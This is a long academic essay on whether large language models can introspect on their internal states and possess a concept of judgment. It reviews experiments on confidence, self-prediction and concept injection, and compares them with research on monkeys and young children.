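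A single yes or no also doesn't distinguish a model that is certain from one that is only leaning toward yes. To get finer estimates, the researchers put each question to selected models 20 times. The average reply of all the models still usually predicted a model's success better than its own 20 replies did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 using all the models and 0.62 using its own replies. A simple program that counted features such as hedging words in the model's reasoning also predicted success better than the model's replies on three of the six benchmarks. The reasoning therefore contained clues to the model's success that its final reply did not reflect.

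These findings are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a model's decision to abstain can depend on an internal signal even if that signal mostly reflects which questions are hard for all models.

### Predicting one's own behavior

Other researchers have looked for privileged access by testing whether a model can predict its own behavior better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they hadn't given. For example, a model might see the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and have to give the second character of its completion. The researchers asked for a property of the completion so that the model couldn't succeed just by completing the sentence, and they didn't let it reason in writing first.

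Models predicted their own behavior badly without training, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, then trained a second model on the same examples. On new kinds of questions, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also did better on itself (49.4%) than Llama did on GPT-4o (36.6%). General ability doesn't explain the advantage, since each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Giving the second model more examples of the first model's behavior didn't help much.

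The researchers then trained GPT-4o to behave more like another model, without new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. GPT-4o therefore wasn't just repeating facts about itself that it had learned in the earlier training.

The advantage was limited to short answers. The models couldn't predict what they would name the main character of a story. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?"

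Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by internally computing the completion "Fuji" and then finding its second letter, "u". This would explain the failures with stories, which are too long to compute internally. The model would be using internal information, but the process needn't involve any thought about the model. Someone asked for the second letter in the name of Japan's highest mountain can think of "Fuji" and then "u" without considering what they would say.

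#### Is a model's access to itself privileged?

If a model predicts its own answers by simulation, a sufficiently similar model should predict them equally well. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore controlled for similarity between models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

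In the first experiment, the models saw pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured a model's underlying preference from the probabilities it gave to the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favored one reply over the other. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

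A model's replies fit the probabilities of similar models better than those of very different ones, but they had no extra advantage in fitting its own. The correlations were also low, never above 0.25, even though the models were good at telling which sentences were grammatical. A second experiment, which asked which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. It included strings of random words, which had no right continuation that could lead the models to agree.

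This is a better control than the one Binder and colleagues used, because it distinguishes a model's self-knowledge from its similarity to itself. But the questions were about English, so a model can properly answer them from what it has learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities. Song and colleagues also didn't train the models to predict themselves, and Binder's models did poorly before such training. The two studies are therefore compatible if training can produce an ability that models don't otherwise show.

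Tests that ask models about themselves have produced a similar negative result. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues studied whether models can report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model that saw the same prompt and text could infer the temperature just as accurately. A model that reports a high temperature after writing a strange sentence may therefore be inferring it from the sentence, as any reader could.

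Some researchers train a model to behave in a certain way and then ask it to describe the behavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models could then describe their code as insecure. Song and colleagues object that the models' original training data may already have linked insecure code with such descriptions.

*Self-interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by training models to make choices, such as between apartments, using randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet. The models could then report the weights, and further training made their reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't report them by repeating what people usually want. To show privileged access, it would also have to report them more accurately than an outside model that had learned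 from the same choices.

### Using confidence without a concept of judgment

If a model's self-assessments match other models' performance as well as its own, that is evidence against privileged access, but Carruthers's theory implies that it is not evidence against a concept of judgment. The model could still think of its answer as a judgment that may be false, and estimate that risk from the kinds of questions models generally get wrong.

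Conversely, the signal that makes Gemma abstain needn't involve such a concept, just as the memory strength that may guide Hampton's monkeys doesn't. Models are more flexible than the monkeys, because they can apply a threshold they have only read about. But to follow the instruction "answer only if you are more than 70% sure", a model may only need to link the number to how readily it abstains.

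The ratings that models give their own answers seem more promising, since the models are asked whether an answer is correct. However, a model that answered "Michael Sugeno" can rate its answer by considering how likely it is that Sugeno won the award. A thought about Sugeno can thus lead to the right reply to a question about a judgment. Evans noticed that people similarly work out whether they believe there will be a third world war by considering the state of the world, not their own mind.

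The Second Chance Game comes closer to requiring a thought about a judgment, because the model is told that its earlier answer was wrong. But the model could still succeed by ruling out the most plausible option and choosing the next best, which requires only thoughts about the options.

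## Experiments that read or alter a model's internal states

When a model rates its own answer, it is hard to tell which internal state the rating depends on. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting a state into the model and checking whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

His method is called *concept injection*. To inject the concept of bread, for example, he would:

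1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average of its activations for the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for bread in particular.
3. Start a new conversation and tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
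4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. While the model processes this question and writes its reply, add a multiple of the bread vector to its activations at one layer.
5. Repeat the conversation without the injection.

If $h$ is the model's list of activations at some position, $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection, step 4 replaces $h$ with:

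$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The model gets the same text on trials with and without an injection, so if it reports an injection more often when there is one, the difference must come from its activations.

Lindsey did this with 50 words. Another model graded the replies and counted a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best strength and the best layer, which in Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. (A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of doing as well.)

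The order of the reply matters because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied any injection, wrote the unrelated word "amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought. In another, it denied the injection and added that the ocean remained calm, so the injected concept of the ocean affected its reply without leading to a correct report.

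Injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also considered whether injecting the concept of bread makes the model more likely to mention bread, which it can do by claiming to detect a thought about bread. When he told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected injections in nine of 50 trials. However, the ability depends heavily on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized an injected concept.

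### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey holds that a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria:

1. *Accuracy.* The description is correct.
2. *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to in training is accurate, but its description isn't grounded.
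3. *Internality.* The state doesn't affect the description by way of text the model has already written, which any reader could use.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model internally registers that it is in the state before it reports this.

He gives an example to show why the last criterion is needed. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies "love". This reply meets the first three criteria, but the model may have registered nothing about its own state before it finished the sentence.

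Lindsey acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of metacognitive representation. His indirect evidence is that a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself answer whether there is an injected thought, so something in the model has to turn the injected state into a "yes". This is a good point, but the extra step could be as simple as the one that lights the thermostat's lamp when the metal strip trembles, which doesn't require the thermostat to represent its own indecision.

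### Words put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey asks the model about something it has apparently said. This is closer to asking someone to look back on a judgment than asking about a planted concept such as bread, which isn't a judgment and which the model hasn't done anything with.

Users can sometimes write part of a language model's reply. Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but he filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked the models whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, they usually answered that it was an accident.

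A model could give this answer just by rereading the conversation, since "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. But it could also use its activations from before the reply, which remain available to it while it processes later text. To test whether it does, Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations for the sentence, before the planted reply. The text stayed the same, but Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

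He tested 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a planted word. To rule out an effect of injection itself, he ran comparison trials with a different injected word. Injecting the planted word after the reply, while the model was processing the question about it, didn't have the same effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against its state before the reply. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injection at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no such effect, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

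This is better evidence of privileged access than most self-reports provide, because an outside reader would see the same conversation with or without the injection. Lindsey describes the injection as fooling the model into accepting the word as its own. But the injection may have made the model likely to say "bread" anyway, in which case "I meant to say it" would be a fair description of its state. Similarly, someone whose craving for bread comes from a drug does want bread, even if they are wrong about why.

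Recognizing an output as one's own is part of what Davidson's man with the missing coin does when he realizes that he was wrong. But a word that comes to mind can't be true or false, and calling it an accident isn't the same as calling it false. Suppose a model is about to answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a user inserts "Canberra" into its answer instead. A model that only checks its output against its earlier state would call the true answer an accident, and it would have accepted the false one.

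The check also needn't involve the concept of an intention. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads may compare the reply with what the model had been about to say. A match could produce the answer "I meant to say that" even if nothing in the model represents its earlier state as a plan. The comparison would then be like the count of shared impressions in van den Berg's dog.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

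In Lindsey's main experiment, a reply counts as successful only if it both reports an injection and names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that these are separate achievements. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one.

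"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and then guess. On their account, some guesses are correct because injecting a concept also makes the model more likely to mention it.

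The wrong guesses alone are not conclusive. If a model had partial access to what was injected, we would expect near misses, such as "butter" for "bread". But the grading instructions called for extreme leniency, so some near misses may have counted as correct.

Other experiments support the conclusion without relying on wrong guesses. In one, the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began to reply. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injections were in the middle and later layers. In another, they made the model appear to have said the concept word earlier in the conversation. This increased correct naming more than detection. For one layer in Qwen, correct naming rose from 6% to 24%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 23% to 34%. Correct guesses also tended to come later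 in the reply than wrong ones.

Their controls show that injection can easily produce strange claims. At many layers, the models were as likely to report that *another* model had received an injection as that they had. Even at a layer where reports about themselves were more common, a strong injection led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injections at a higher rate, so a tendency to make strange claims doesn't fully explain those reports, but a raw detection rate clearly overstates self-monitoring.

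#### The default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They used a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many *features*, each of which responds to some pattern. One group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" and is most active when there is no injection. Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Once the gates' activity is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

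To test this account, the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their activity from injection trials without injecting anything, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. To measure naming separately, they began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Returning the gates to normal then reduced correct naming only from 58% to 46%, so detection and naming seem to depend on largely different mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had argued.

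Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects. For example, one that responds to geological terms becomes active when the researchers inject "granite". This suggests a first-order account, in which the model represents granite in an unrelated conversation and the mismatch turns off the default "no". On this account, the model doesn't represent its own representation of granite.

The gates probably developed during later training. Models that had only learned to predict text couldn't tell injection trials from others. At this stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another family of models, false alarms disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, whichever of the tested topics the pairs covered. Later training also seems to make models too ready to deny having thoughts. Removing a pattern of activity linked to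 refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

### Signals that don't reach the reply

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar hidden ability in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, including a fixed reply. After stopping the injection, they asked the model about it. To answer correctly, the model had to use what the injection had left in its stored activations.

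The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to "yes". With a plain question, this was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document explaining how a model could use its earlier activations, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after its last layer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to almost 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then dropped sharply. The model can therefore reply "no" even when "yes" was highly probable a few layers earlier.

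The effect of the prompt is hard to interpret. Qwen reached its highest accuracy, 84% where guessing gives 50%, when the prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient with a page of meaningless filler text. It did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they correctly described the injection, so it apparently couldn't identify the kind of change they had made. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that helped Qwen reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

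Injection barely changed the model's answers to factual questions with obvious answers, but it changed answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In several conditions, it changed these answers more than it changed answers about injection. Part of the change in answers about injection may therefore occur because injection disturbs any answer the model isn't sure of.

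#### Which concept was it?

Disturbing uncertain answers wouldn't tell the model *which* concept the researchers had injected. They tested this by asking it to choose from a list of nine, and measured the result in bits of *mutual information*:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $X$ is the injected concept and $Y$ is the model's choice. The measure is 0 bits if the choice is unrelated to the injection and $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17, bits if the choice always reveals the concept. The document raised the measure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. A model that always recognized two of the nine concepts and gave one fixed answer for the rest would score about 0.99 bits. With the best prompt, the measure was 1.66 bits, and the model almost always recognized "programming" but never recognized "cats" or "bread".

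This seems to conflict with the view that detection doesn't depend on what the researchers injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injected concept may simply persist in the activations and make its name a more likely choice. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation. Their model scored best at choosing the concept with a prompt under which it couldn't tell whether anything had been injected, as we would expect if naming a concept and detecting an injection are separate.

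### Predicting labels made from activations

Some researchers read a model's states instead of altering them, and then test whether the model can predict what they read. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her. They gave each description a score:

$$s = w \cdot h$$

The researchers computed a score for each description from the model's activations $h$ and a direction $w$ that they chose in advance. They labelled each score high or low, showed the model some descriptions with their labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

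Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model could have learned the labels from the descriptions. Ji-An's group had found one of their directions by training a classifier to separate ethical from unethical actions, so the labels for that direction mostly indicated whether an action was unethical. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical and unethical labels before training the classifier, the direction became arbitrary, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

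Ji-An's group had also used the directions along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from only the model's representations of the words before any layer had processed them. The classifiers did as well as the model or better.

The shuffled labels are weaker evidence than the classifiers. To learn an arbitrary direction, the model would have to work out which of a huge number of possible directions the labels followed. A few hundred examples might not be enough even for a system that could observe all its activations. Singh and colleagues got a similar result with more examples in another model. But failing to learn such a label doesn't show that a model has no access to its states.

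Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) used labels that are closer to judgments. They gave models a false claim and then a question about it. For example, a prompt might cite an anonymous Reddit post for the claim that the musician Toko Yasuda plays piano, when she actually plays guitar, and then ask what she plays. To measure how strongly the model represented each answer, they copied its activations into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then mentioned that answer. The score was the share of layers and steps at which it did:

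$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{N L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \psi(h_i^l, b)$$

Here $b$ is an answer such as "guitar", $N$ is the number of tokens in the model's reply and $L$ is the number of layers. The function $\psi$ is 1 if copying the activations $h_i^l$ makes the model mention the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers sorted the scores into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from 30 examples.

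Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one, and Gemma 3 27B was right 48% and 42% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Singh and colleagues also trained classifiers that saw only the names of the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers were more accurate than the models in every case, at 50% and 55% for Llama's scores and 57% and 50% for Gemma's. A model's answers may, for instance, be harder to shift on subjects that appear often in its training data, and names give a clue to how common a subject is.

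The comparison shows that a model could perform this well without observing any conflict between its beliefs. The models may still have used their internal states, since they could have solved the task either way. The comparison doesn't show that the classifiers are better learners than the models, because the classifiers had 450 examples to learn from.

### Two conditions and an alarm

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions that an experiment must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense:

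- *Privileged access.* The report must depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals.
- *Second-order computation.* The report must come from a representation that is about another representation, such as "my normal representation was manipulated".

Concept injection establishes privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection, but the tests with labels do not. Privileged access isn't enough to show introspection, though, since everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model uses its activations when it labels a film review as negative, and nobody would call that introspection.

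To show that an accurate report about an internal state isn't enough either, Singh and colleagues imagine an alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passes a threshold. The number is the length, or norm, of the list of activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the injected vector $v$ has length 1, the new length is given by:

$$\lVert h + \alpha v\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,(h\cdot v) + \alpha^2$$

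Suppose the activations normally have a length of 10 and the alarm goes off above 12. If the vector is unrelated to the current activations, so that $h\cdot v$ is 0, an injection of strength 4 gives a length of 10.8, which does not set off the alarm, and an injection of strength 8 gives 12.8, which does. But if another concept's vector points partly against the activations, with $h\cdot v = -3$, an injection of strength 8 gives only 10.8.

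This alarm would produce no false positives as long as normal activations stay below the threshold. It would miss weak injections, detect some concepts better than others, and could not identify which concept it had detected. The models in these experiments behave in much the same way. But the alarm does not represent the activations *as* activations, just as a smoke detector does not represent smoke as evidence of a fire.

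Macar and colleagues found that the length of the injected vector doesn't explain detection in Gemma. No single direction explains it either, since in some pairs of opposite vectors, both trigger detection. The mechanism is therefore more complicated than this alarm. But an alarm with thousands of sensors could still be just an alarm, so the mechanism's complexity doesn't show whether the second condition is met.

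Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for this condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. On Millikan's theory, whether the condition is met would depend on what the signal was for. Models had never encountered injections in training, so the gates can't have developed to signal them. If the gates developed because detecting things that don't fit the conversation is useful, the theory gives some reason to say that they represent this mismatch rather than a change in the model's own activations.

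#### Injected states or manipulative prompts?

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections in particular or anything unusual. On some trials, they injected nothing but began the prompt with a long passage telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything revolved around it. In one version of the test, the model could report only an injected thought or nothing. The models reported an injection this often:

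| Model | No manipulation | Injected concept | Manipulative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often after the manipulative prompt as after a real injection. This fits the view that Gemma detects something unusual, but the test is a little unfair. Gemma had no way to report a manipulative prompt, and a prompt that tells someone what to obsess over might reasonably count as injecting a thought.

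The other version of the test added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| Trial | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulative prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When there was an injection, Llama blamed the prompt almost as often as the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that it can't reliably tell the two apart, but their table contains weak evidence that it can to some extent. Among the replies that reported any manipulation, 52% named an injection when there was one, compared with 38% after a manipulative prompt. The difference may not mean much, because results varied a lot between concepts and the researchers reported the injection settings that worked best. With another wording, Llama did no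 better than chance.

Llama also answered "nothing" in over half the trials with a manipulative prompt, although a person could have identified the manipulation from the text without introspection. Some of the model's errors may therefore reflect poor reading or a habit of denial, rather than an inability to tell where an unusual state came from.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that models can report interventions on their states, not that models have second-order representations. They leave open whether the signal in their model's later layers would distinguish an injection from a manipulative prompt. They also question one of the negative results, in which Qwen 2.5 72B never reported real injections in the two-answer test of Singh and colleagues. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, the same model reached 79% to 94% accuracy when the prompt included any of their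 documents, even filler text. A model's failure with one or two prompts is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the ability to report injections.

Although their papers' titles suggest more disagreement, both groups accept that models can respond to changes in their activations that the text doesn't reveal, and neither claims to have shown that a model represents those changes as changes in its own representations. Qwen did equally well when told about retraining instead of injection. This supports Singh and colleagues' reading, because the correct description should have helped a model that represented what had happened to its activations.

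### From a reportable state to a thought about a judgment

Someone who judges that the bread is stale can usually say so, reason from it and decide to buy another loaf. The philosopher Ned Block calls information that is available for such uses *access conscious*. Lindsey suggests his results could arguably be evidence for a form of access consciousness in language models. But a judgment can be available for these uses without the person thinking of it as a judgment.

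A reply such as "I detect an injected thought about bread" mentions a thought, but the prompt supplied the idea of an injected thought. The thought is also only a concept, and merely thinking of bread can't be right or wrong. Lindsey suggests that future experiments could inject representations of whole statements. A model injected with "the bread is stale" might then report that the bread is stale, which would be a statement about bread rather than about a judgment. To represent the judgment as a judgment, the model would have to represent that it took the bread to be stale and that this could be false.

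If one process detects that something is unusual and another makes "bread" the most likely word, the reply may combine their results without anything in the model having represented a thought about bread. Kant's example of a verse is similar, since each person in it thinks only one word. After writing the whole sentence, the model can process it and perhaps represent what it means, but it would then be learning about its own state by reading, as anyone else could.

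## Which results would show a concept of judgment

People acquire a concept of judgment as they grow up, so studies of children can show which abilities come before it. Toddlers act on their own uncertainty at 20 months, about two years before most children can say that they used to believe something false.

### Children before they understand false belief

In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, waited 3 to 12 seconds, and then let the infant point to a box. On some trials a curtain blocked the infant's view of the hiding. Half the infants had learned that they could turn to a parent for help instead of pointing.

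When these infants pointed, they chose the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. They asked for help more often after longer delays and when they hadn't seen where the toy went. Each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, so they had little chance to learn from rewards which trials to avoid. Fourteen of the 40 never asked for help, and they were right only 56% of the time.

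Asking for help may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. The group that could ask made fewer wrong choices than the other group but just as many right ones. An infant who has forgotten where the toy is will guess right half the time, so asking instead of guessing should reduce right and wrong choices about equally. The infants may also have paid more attention because the game involved a parent. But greater attention wouldn't explain why they asked more often on harder trials.

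An infant could do all this by turning to a parent whenever no location comes to mind. Goupil and colleagues reply that infants in the other group didn't look at their parents more often on hard trials. This makes an automatic reaction unlikely, but the infants who asked for help could have learned during training to turn to a parent when no location came to mind.

Children have much more trouble with their own past mistakes, as Gopnik and Astington found with their candy box of pencils. In a version with a tube of Smarties, about 70% of three-year-olds said they had expected pencils. In *Growing out of your own mind*, Sobel (2023) analyzed the answers of 1,231 children between three and five, most of whom had found birthday candles in a crayon box. Only 52% could say what they had first thought was in the box, and 55% could say what someone who had never seen the box would think. The children's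 average age was slightly over four, and older children did better.

Poor memory is unlikely to be the whole reason children fail the question about their own earlier belief. The children found it about as hard to predict what someone else will think, which doesn't require remembering their own earlier belief. Memory could still play a part, since Sobel suggests that older children may fail because what they now know distorts their memory.

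Sobel also found that the youngest children did slightly better on questions about their own past belief than about another person's, while the oldest did slightly worse. This is some evidence that, contrary to Carruthers's view, young children have access to their own beliefs that they don't have to other people's. But the effect is so small that an experiment with 200 children in each age group would detect it less than half the time.

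The gap between acting on uncertainty and understanding false belief may be smaller than these questions suggest. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) cite experiments on spontaneous reactions suggesting that children understand others' false beliefs well before the age of four, though Sobel notes that researchers disagree about how well such results replicate. If toddlers lack the concept of judgment, their requests for help show that a creature can act on its uncertainty without that concept, so the same behavior in a monkey or a model is only weak evidence of it.

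### Taking a second reading

Noticing a mistake seems to require more than feeling unsure. Fleming and Daw (2017) explain in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* what kind of system can notice its mistakes. Suppose dots on a screen drift either right ($d = +1$) or left ($d = -1$). An observer gets a noisy reading $x$ of the drift, normally distributed with mean $d$ and standard deviation 1, and answers "right" if $x$ is above zero.

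If the observer has only this reading and both directions are equally common, its confidence in the answer "right" should be:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

A reading of +0.2 gives a confidence of 60%. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because any reading that favored "left" would have made the observer answer "left". This observer can be unsure of its answer, but it can't conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

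Now suppose the observer answers on the basis of $x$ but assesses the answer using another reading, $y$, with its own independent noise. If it has answered "right", the odds that it is correct are:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = e^{2y}\times\frac{\Phi(1)}{\Phi(-1)}$$

The factor $e^{2y}$ is how likely the reading $y$ is if the dots drift right, divided by how likely it is if they drift left. The other factor is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is about 5.3 because the observer is right 84% of the time. If $y$ is −1.5, then $e^{2y}$ is about 0.05 and the odds are about 0.26. The observer's confidence in its answer is then 21%, so it should now think that it has probably made a mistake.

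The answer counts as evidence here because it depends on a reading that the assessment can't use directly. If $y$ is zero, it gives no information about the dots, but the observer should still be 84% confident. Its confidence falls below 50% only if $y$ is below −0.83, which happens after 57% of its incorrect answers of "right" and 3% of its correct ones.

The readings needn't be fully independent, but the more alike they are, the fewer errors the observer can detect. If they are identical, the observer effectively has only one reading. A language model that checks its answer by repeating the computation that produced it may have the same problem.

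#### Errors without new evidence

An observer can also detect its errors if it keeps watching after it answers. If it answers "right" and then sees the dots drift left, it can add the new evidence to its original reading and conclude that "left" was correct. To show that it detected the error in some other way, an experimenter has to withhold new evidence after the answer.

Switching off the screen may not stop a person from extracting new evidence about the dots they have just judged. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, report that people often notice their mistakes without feedback, apparently because the brain goes on processing after the decision. A language model usually still has the question in its input after answering, so it can extract more evidence from it while writing each later word. Researchers could remove the question before asking the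 model to assess its answer, though some of what the model computed from the question may still be available in its stored activations.

Fleming and Daw also suggest testing whether people assess their answers better after giving them than before, as they should if they use those answers as evidence. They cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues (2016), in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Those who decided before rating their confidence were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than those who rated it first. This fits the prediction, but deciding may also have made people examine the word more closely.

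Even clear evidence that an animal or language model detects errors would not show that it has a concept of judgment, since a temperature controller that checks its sensor against a reference thermometer also detects errors.

Adding more levels of checking doesn't change this. In *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023) found that people could judge the quality of their own confidence ratings. The controller could similarly have a third thermometer that checks the reference one and still have no general idea of what it is to be wrong.

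### What a concept would add

A thinker with a concept of judgment should be able to apply it to any judgment they can think about, as the generality constraint requires. This suggests four kinds of test, which experimenters could adapt for animals and language models.

#### One standard for oneself and others

Fleming and Daw note that assessing one's own choice takes the same computation as assessing another person's. The equation for two readings also applies if you answered from $x$ and I have the reading $y$.

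To test this in monkeys, an experimenter could let a monkey look at patches of dots through two screens, one clear and one that blurs everything but looks clear from the other side. The monkey would then watch a second monkey answer from behind each screen, and bet on whether the answers were right. The first monkey wouldn't see the dots the second was judging, so it couldn't just check whether it would have given the same answer. If it bet less on answers from behind the blurring screen, without any training in betting on others, it would seem to understand that the other monkey's answers could be wrong for the same reason as its own.

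For a language model, researchers could look for an internal state that occurs when the model identifies its own answer as wrong. They could then check whether the same state occurs when it identifies someone else's answer as wrong, and whether altering the state changes both assessments. They would also need to test false sentences that nobody has presented as true, such as a line about talking bread in a fairy tale. If the state occurred there too, it might represent only that the sentence is false, not that anyone has made a false judgment.

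#### New kinds of judgment

Kornell's monkeys transferred their betting from perception to memory, but they could have done so by betting low after slow answers. A better test would include a task in which quick answers are often wrong, for example because a picture of a banana tempts the monkey to touch it. A monkey that relied on its response time would then bet high on many wrong answers.

To avoid familiar phrases about mistakes, researchers could teach a language model to write a made-up word, "blick", after its own errors in arithmetic, and then see whether it also writes "blick" after its errors about grammar or pictures. The test would have to include easy questions that the model gets wrong and hard ones that it gets right, since the model could otherwise take "blick" to mean "difficult".

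#### Being wrong and being out of date

You judge on Monday that the bread is fresh, and on Friday you find it stale. Your judgment was right if the bread went stale after Monday, and wrong if it was already stale when you made it. Either way, you now judge that the bread is stale, so a creature that only updates its beliefs about the world could treat the two cases alike.

Infants make a similar distinction. Gweon and Schulz found that 16-month-olds who can't get a toy to work ask for help more often when they are the more likely cause than when the toy is. Failing to work a toy isn't a false judgment, but an experimenter could study judgments in the same way. A monkey might look through a dirty window and judge that two fruits are the same, then find that they are different. On half of the trials, it would see a person swap one of the fruits between the judgment and the discovery. The monkey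 has a reason to recheck other things it judged through that window if it thinks it misjudged the fruits, but not if it thinks the swap made them different.

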